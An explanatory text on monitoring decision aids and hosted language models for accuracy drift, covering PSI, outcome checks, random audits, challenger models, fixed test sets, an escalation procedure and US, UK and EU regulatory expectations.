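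The Frankfurt experiment makes it plausible that regular practice helps, but did not test this, since nobody alternated between aided and unaided choices. The results do hint at how practice might help. By chance, the aid's first prediction was wrong for 12% of those who had it, about 18 people. They overruled 26% of later predictions, compared with 20% for the other aid users. After the aid was removed, they made the best choice 65.4% of the time, about as often as people who had never had it, compared with 61.4% for the other aid users. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance, but it suggests that users who expect an aid to make mistakes keep working out the answer for themselves.

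## How organisations monitor aids, and what is left to users

A loan officer with 50 applications a month gets little evidence about her decision aid, however carefully she records it. Her employer can pool the records of everyone who uses the aid and run checks that no single user could. Each check detects only some of the ways an aid can go wrong.

### Monitoring the inputs

The quickest check looks only at the cases the aid receives, so nobody has to wait for outcomes. Analysts sort past cases into bins, such as age bands, and compare each bin's share of recent cases with its share of past ones. The population stability index (PSI) turns the comparison into one number:

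PSI = sum over all bins of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

The expected shares come from the past cases and the actual shares from the recent ones. Suppose half of a lender's past applicants were under 40, and 70% of recent ones are. The under-40 bin adds 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.067, and the other bin adds −0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5), or 0.102, so the PSI is about 0.17. Analysts commonly treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change. These limits are conventions and don't correspond to any particular loss of accuracy.

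In the earlier credit example, the share of salaried applicants fell from 80% to 50%, which would have given a PSI of 0.42, and accuracy fell from 86% to 80%. If the share had instead risen to 95%, the PSI would have been 0.23, almost a large change, but accuracy would have risen to 89%.

The PSI formula doesn't include outcomes, so the PSI can stay at zero despite concept drift. If the invented factory plans the same hours after changing its production process, the actual share equals the expected share in every bin, so every term in the sum is zero. A PSI calculated for the forecasts would also be zero, because the same inputs produce the same forecasts.

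Input monitoring is better at catching faulty data. If some machines stop reporting their hours, the recorded totals fall into a lower bin, and an analyst can investigate before the accounts close.

The PSI also rises by chance when there are few cases. With ten equal bins and 50 applications a month, it averages about 0.2 even if nothing has changed, and it exceeds 0.25 in roughly a quarter of months. With 1,000 applications it averages about 0.01. A small lender should therefore use two or three bins, or wait for more cases.

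### Comparing recommendations with outcomes

An organisation can measure a decision aid's accuracy directly only by comparing its predictions with actual outcomes. Banks call this comparison "outcomes analysis", and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) includes it as part of checking whether a model works. If errors persist beyond the limits a bank has chosen, the bank may have reason to adjust or rebuild the model.

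The firm has to save each recommendation when the aid makes it. If analysts refit the aid in June and run the new version on January's cases, they learn how well the new version fits those cases, but not how accurate the original recommendations were.

It also has to keep the aid's figure separate from any changes staff made to it. Otherwise, as with Zillow, nobody can tell whether the aid's figure or the staff's changes caused a loss. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's bank supervisor, expects banks to report a model's results both with and without manual adjustments (*Model risk management principles for banks*, 2023).

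### Estimating accuracy before outcomes arrive

A lender that waits a year for outcomes can estimate an aid's accuracy in the meantime if the aid gives an accurate confidence score with each recommendation. The estimate is the average score. Suppose the aid gives 600 of 1,000 recommendations a score of 95% and the other 400 a score of 75%. About 570 of the first group and 300 of the second should be right, or 87% overall. If only 300 of the next 1,000 score 95% and the rest score 75%, the estimate drops to 81%. The lender can see this drop long before any of the borrowers default.

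Analysts can also reweight old outcomes to match the new mix of cases. When the self-employed share of applicants rises from 20% to 50%, they count each old self-employed case 2.5 times and each salaried case 0.625 times. This gives the correct 80% for the credit aid. The method cannot work for kinds of applicant that are absent from the old records.

Both estimates depend on the relation between inputs and outcomes staying the same. Imagine two factories that were identical until one changed its production process. They plan the same hours, and the aid gives them the same forecasts with the same confidence. Any calculation that leaves out the accounts will give both the same estimate of accuracy, so if the change has affected the aid's accuracy, the estimate is wrong for at least one of them. These methods can therefore estimate how much accuracy is lost to covariate shift, but an unchanged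 estimate is no evidence against concept drift.

### Random audits

In an audit, a firm finds the correct answer for some randomly chosen cases, even when that is expensive. Audits are the main way for a firm to learn outcomes it would otherwise never see.

The earlier lender did not notice its aid's accuracy fall from 89% to 77%, because it refused 300 applicants in every 1,000 and never saw their outcomes. It could have checked by lending to 30 of those 300, chosen at random. Before the change, seven or eight of the 30 would typically have repaid, and afterwards 19 or 20. If the lender investigated whenever 13 or more repaid, it would detect the change over 99% of the time, with a false alarm in about 2% of batches. It could also estimate the aid's overall accuracy, usually to within about three percentage points, by counting each of the 30 as ten applicants.

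The drawback is that around 22 of the 30 default while the aid is still good. The lender could make the audit loans small, but it would then learn only whether people repay small loans, which may be easier to repay than the amounts they asked for. In a cheaper audit, a second officer decides the case without seeing the aid's recommendation. This measures only how often the aid agrees with the officer, who may also be wrong.

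Random selection also helps when acting on a forecast changes the outcome. An accounts department that phones customers who seem likely to pay late could make no call about ten randomly chosen invoices in every 100 flagged, and judge the aid by whether those ten are paid late.

### Running a rival model alongside

Many firms run a second model in the background, which the Prudential Regulation Authority calls a "challenger". It can be very simple. At the invented factory, the challenger could multiply last month's cost per machine hour by next month's planned hours. Suppose the factory runs 4,000 hours every month and overhead normally differs from the aid's forecast by £5,000 in either direction. The challenger's forecast would normally be off by about £7,000, because it also includes last month's random variation. But after the change in production, the aid's forecast is £18,000 too low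 every month, while the challenger's is that far off only in the first month.

Comparing the aid's errors with those of an alternative model is fairer than using a fixed error limit when something unusual affects both. If a cold January makes both forecasts £20,000 too low, the aid probably hasn't become worse than the alternative.

The gap between the two forecasts is harder to interpret. In the second month after the change, the rival forecasts £86,000 and the aid £68,000, but that £18,000 gap only repeats the first month's error. A rival that used different information, such as quoted prices for electricity and maintenance, could differ from the aid's forecast before the first month's accounts close. Two models fitted to the same old records may keep producing similar forecasts even though both are wrong.

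### Checking a hosted language model

A firm that uses a language model hosted by a supplier needs to know whether the model itself has changed. It can check by giving the model the same test set, a collection of questions with known answers, every week.

Suppose the set has 200 questions about suppliers, and the model gets 180 right one week and 170 the next. With different questions each week, chance could easily explain the gap. With the same questions, the firm can focus on those where the result changed. If 14 went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, a split that uneven would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. A firm that tests every week should still repeat the test before acting, because chance alone will produce a split like this once or twice a year.

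Detecting small declines in accuracy requires large test sets. Anthropic's internal tests at first missed the 3% drop that followed its instruction to keep answers short. If a firm used new questions in each test run, it would need about 1,800 per run to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 87%. Faults that affect few requests are even harder to detect. When 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, as in Anthropic's 2025 incident, on average fewer than two questions in a 200-question test would reach those servers.

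A firm can also pin the version by requesting a particular dated model instead of whichever is current. This prevents surprise upgrades, but the supplier can still change the machines that run the model, as in Anthropic's 2025 faults. Suppliers eventually retire old versions. Before switching, a firm can run both versions on the same live cases and compare each one's outputs with the outcomes. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to make this comparison when they change any model substantially.

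Neither practice protects against changes in the business. If higher interest rates start to bankrupt suppliers that would once have survived, a pinned model will score the same on last year's questions but give worse advice about current suppliers.

The combination of results can help analysts find the cause of a problem:

| What has happened | PSI of the inputs | Errors against outcomes | Fixed test set |
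|---|---|---|---|
| Different mix of cases | rises | may rise or fall | same score |
| Concept drift alone | no change | usually rise | same score |
| Faulty input data | usually rises | usually rise | same score |
| Supplier's model gets worse | no change | rise | lower score |

A new mix of cases and a faulty data feed can look identical in the table. Someone who knows how many hours the machines actually ran can quickly tell them apart.

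### One complete procedure

A firm that detects a fall in accuracy still has to act on it. Suppose a company uses the overhead forecast at 12 factories, and each factory's forecast errors normally have a standard deviation of £5,000. The company could agree on the following procedure before anything goes wrong.

1. Each month the finance system saves every forecast and subtracts it from the actual overhead, keeping the plus or minus sign.

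2. An investigation starts if a factory's error exceeds £15,000 in one month, or exceeds £8,000 in the same direction two months running. If errors follow a bell curve, this produces one false alarm about every ten months across all 12 factories. An £18,000 shortfall triggers it in the first month 73% of the time, and by the second month 99% of the time. A slow rise in costs could go on for months without triggering it, so the company should also review each factory's average error over the past year.

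3. One named person, say the head of financial planning, receives the alarm and can suspend the forecast for that factory. She should not be the analyst who built it.

4. She writes to the controllers the same day. A useful message would be: "Forecasts for the Leeds factory are running about £18,000 a month too low. Use the fallback below for Leeds. The other factories are not affected." It gives the size of the error and where it applies, so controllers elsewhere don't abandon a good forecast.

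5. Until the analysts have found the cause, the Leeds controller budgets from the simple rival, last month's cost per machine hour multiplied by the planned hours. Because it has been running in the background, everyone knows how accurate it is.

6. The repaired aid runs unseen for three months, and returns if its average error is below £6,000 in either direction. A good repair passes 96% of the time. One that leaves the forecasts £9,000 short passes about 15% of the time.

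Without the last step, the fallback could easily become permanent. The controllers would then under-rely on the repaired aid, budgeting from a rule with errors of £7,000 when the aid's errors were £5,000.

### What official rules require

Few official texts deal with monitoring of this kind. Most apply only to banks, and the main ones are guidance.

**United States.** From 2011 until April 2026, American banks followed SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter on the risks of relying on models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the new text, monitoring means checking whether a model still performs as expected as products, clients and market conditions change. The regulators recommend the same checks for models bought from suppliers, and they want banks to listen to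 what users say about a model.

SR 26-2 is not binding. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act if poor control of a model breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. The guidance excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and generative AI, including language models. It therefore covers a bank's statistical credit score but not a language model that assesses the same borrower.

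The OCC (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency), which supervises national banks and was one of the three regulators, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. In November it addressed generative AI in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. ("Super intelligence" is the US executive branch's new name for AI.) Performance monitoring is one of the framework's 16 components. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC accepts that checking a system once may not be enough when a supplier's update can change the system's behaviour. But the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

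Bank examiners may use the OCC's playbook to decide what to ask. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) reports that one question is whether suppliers must warn a bank before they change how their AI works. The OCC also does not count merely clicking "approve" as real human oversight.

Guidance can have more force in practice than its wording suggests, because a bank whose examiner keeps asking about monitoring has a clear reason to do it. An opinion article in American Banker points out that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act, although it is labelled guidance. That finding concerns whether Congress can review the text and does not by itself oblige banks to follow it.

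**United Kingdom.** The Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its expectations are not legal rules, but they are much more specific than the American ones. Under it, firms are expected to set limits for acceptable performance, name an owner for each model and consider restricting a model that breaches its limits. They are also expected to tell users promptly when a model keeps missing its targets but stays in use, and to analyse results from their own cases when they use a supplier's model.

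In the UK, Prudential Regulation Authority policy also gives users a formal role. A model's owner is accountable for its performance, but owners, users and validators share responsibility for monitoring it. Users must also take its known limitations into account. The principles apply regardless of technology, so they could cover a language model that meets the authority's definition of a model.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what a "deployer", an organisation that uses such a system, will have to do. The deployer must monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the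 supplier and the authorities and stop using the system. A fall in accuracy that only costs the firm money would therefore not require it to stop.

The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A lender that learns its outcomes after a year would need to keep the logs longer to use them to measure accuracy. Banks can satisfy the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial law.

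These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay allows time to publish technical standards. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that the systems in sensitive areas include those that assess creditworthiness, and that most systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design. A lender could therefore introduce a credit aid in November 2027, never update it and never come under these duties, even though an aid that nobody has updated is especially likely to be out of date.

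None of these monitoring requirements covers a manufacturer's overhead forecast. Whether anyone checks it is up to the manufacturer.

### Who should detect a fall

One argument against relying on users is that each sees too few outcomes to detect a change quickly. Suppose a lender has 20 officers, each with 50 resolved decisions a month, and accepts one false alarm every 20 months. If the aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, a CUSUM on one officer's cases takes nearly three months on average to detect the drop, and she has to do her usual work during that time. A CUSUM on all 20 officers' cases takes about 390 outcomes, or 12 days.

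Users are also inconsistent. In the scratch experiment by Tan and colleagues, people detected a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% about 53% of the time and raised false alarms about 18% of the time. If 20 officers independently behaved the same way, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of them reported a fall when there was none, so a manager who investigated every report would almost always have one to investigate.

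But a manager who waited for eight of the 20 officers to complain would have a false alarm only 2% of the time and would detect the real fall 92% of the time. These rates are optimistic, since Tan's participants were looking for a fall and could check every answer immediately. Software that counted errors in the same 2,000 outcomes would do better still, because the good aid would make about 200 errors, give or take 13, and the worse one about 300. Counting complaints is therefore most useful where outcomes are late or nobody records them.

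The strongest reason to involve users is that they know things that are not in the data. A controller can see engineers installing a production line weeks before its costs appear in the accounts. A loan officer can hear that a local factory is closing while its employees' repayment records are still perfect. Calculations from past outcomes cannot anticipate either change, however many outcomes the firm pools.

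Users also notice errors that nobody thought to measure. A language model might correctly conclude that a supplier is sound but cite a contract that does not exist. If the firm scores only the conclusion, it records a correct answer, but a manager who reads the draft can see the false citation. In both of Anthropic's episodes, users noticed problems that the company's tests had missed, though their complaints did not lead to immediate fixes.

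Central monitoring also depends on the people who run it. An analyst whose bonus depends on the aid's success has a reason to set a lenient threshold. The Federal Reserve warns about such conflicts of interest, and the UK principles call for validators who are independent of the developers. A small firm may have no analyst, in which case only the aid's users could detect a fall in accuracy.

No matter who detects a fall in accuracy, users decide what to do with the next recommendation. A central alarm that takes 12 days to go off can't help officers with the applications they decide in the first 11. After the alarm, an officer still has to judge whether a warning about self-employed applicants matters for the applicant she is assessing.

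### A division of work

These arguments suggest that the organisation and the users should each do the part they do better. The organisation would save every recommendation and outcome, test for falls in accuracy, audit cases at random and check its suppliers' models. Users would report changes in the business and errors that look strange, using a form short enough to fill in between applications. They would not have to work out whether accuracy had fallen overall.

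The aid's owner would consider both kinds of evidence together. If officers in one region report that a large employer is closing, the owner could count that region's errors separately and lower the alarm threshold there. After an alarm, the owner would tell users which recommendations to doubt and what to use instead, and users would still decide individual cases.

The evidence for dividing the work this way is indirect. The arithmetic shows that pooled outcomes reveal a fall in accuracy sooner, and Anthropic's faults show that users can notice problems that tests miss. In the official guidance, the American regulators cite their own experience of supervising banks and comments from the industry. None of the experiments in earlier sections compared a firm that divided the work this way with one that left it to users or to software, over the months that a gradual fall would take.

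How users would respond is also uncertain. Those who know that someone else is monitoring the aid might stop looking for errors and send in fewer reports. An alarm about one factory might make controllers distrust the forecasts for all twelve, or they might ignore it if the previous two alarms were false. The next time an aid became less accurate, a company with many branches could warn a random half of them and compare how closely each half followed the bad recommendations. This would mean withholding the warning from the other half.
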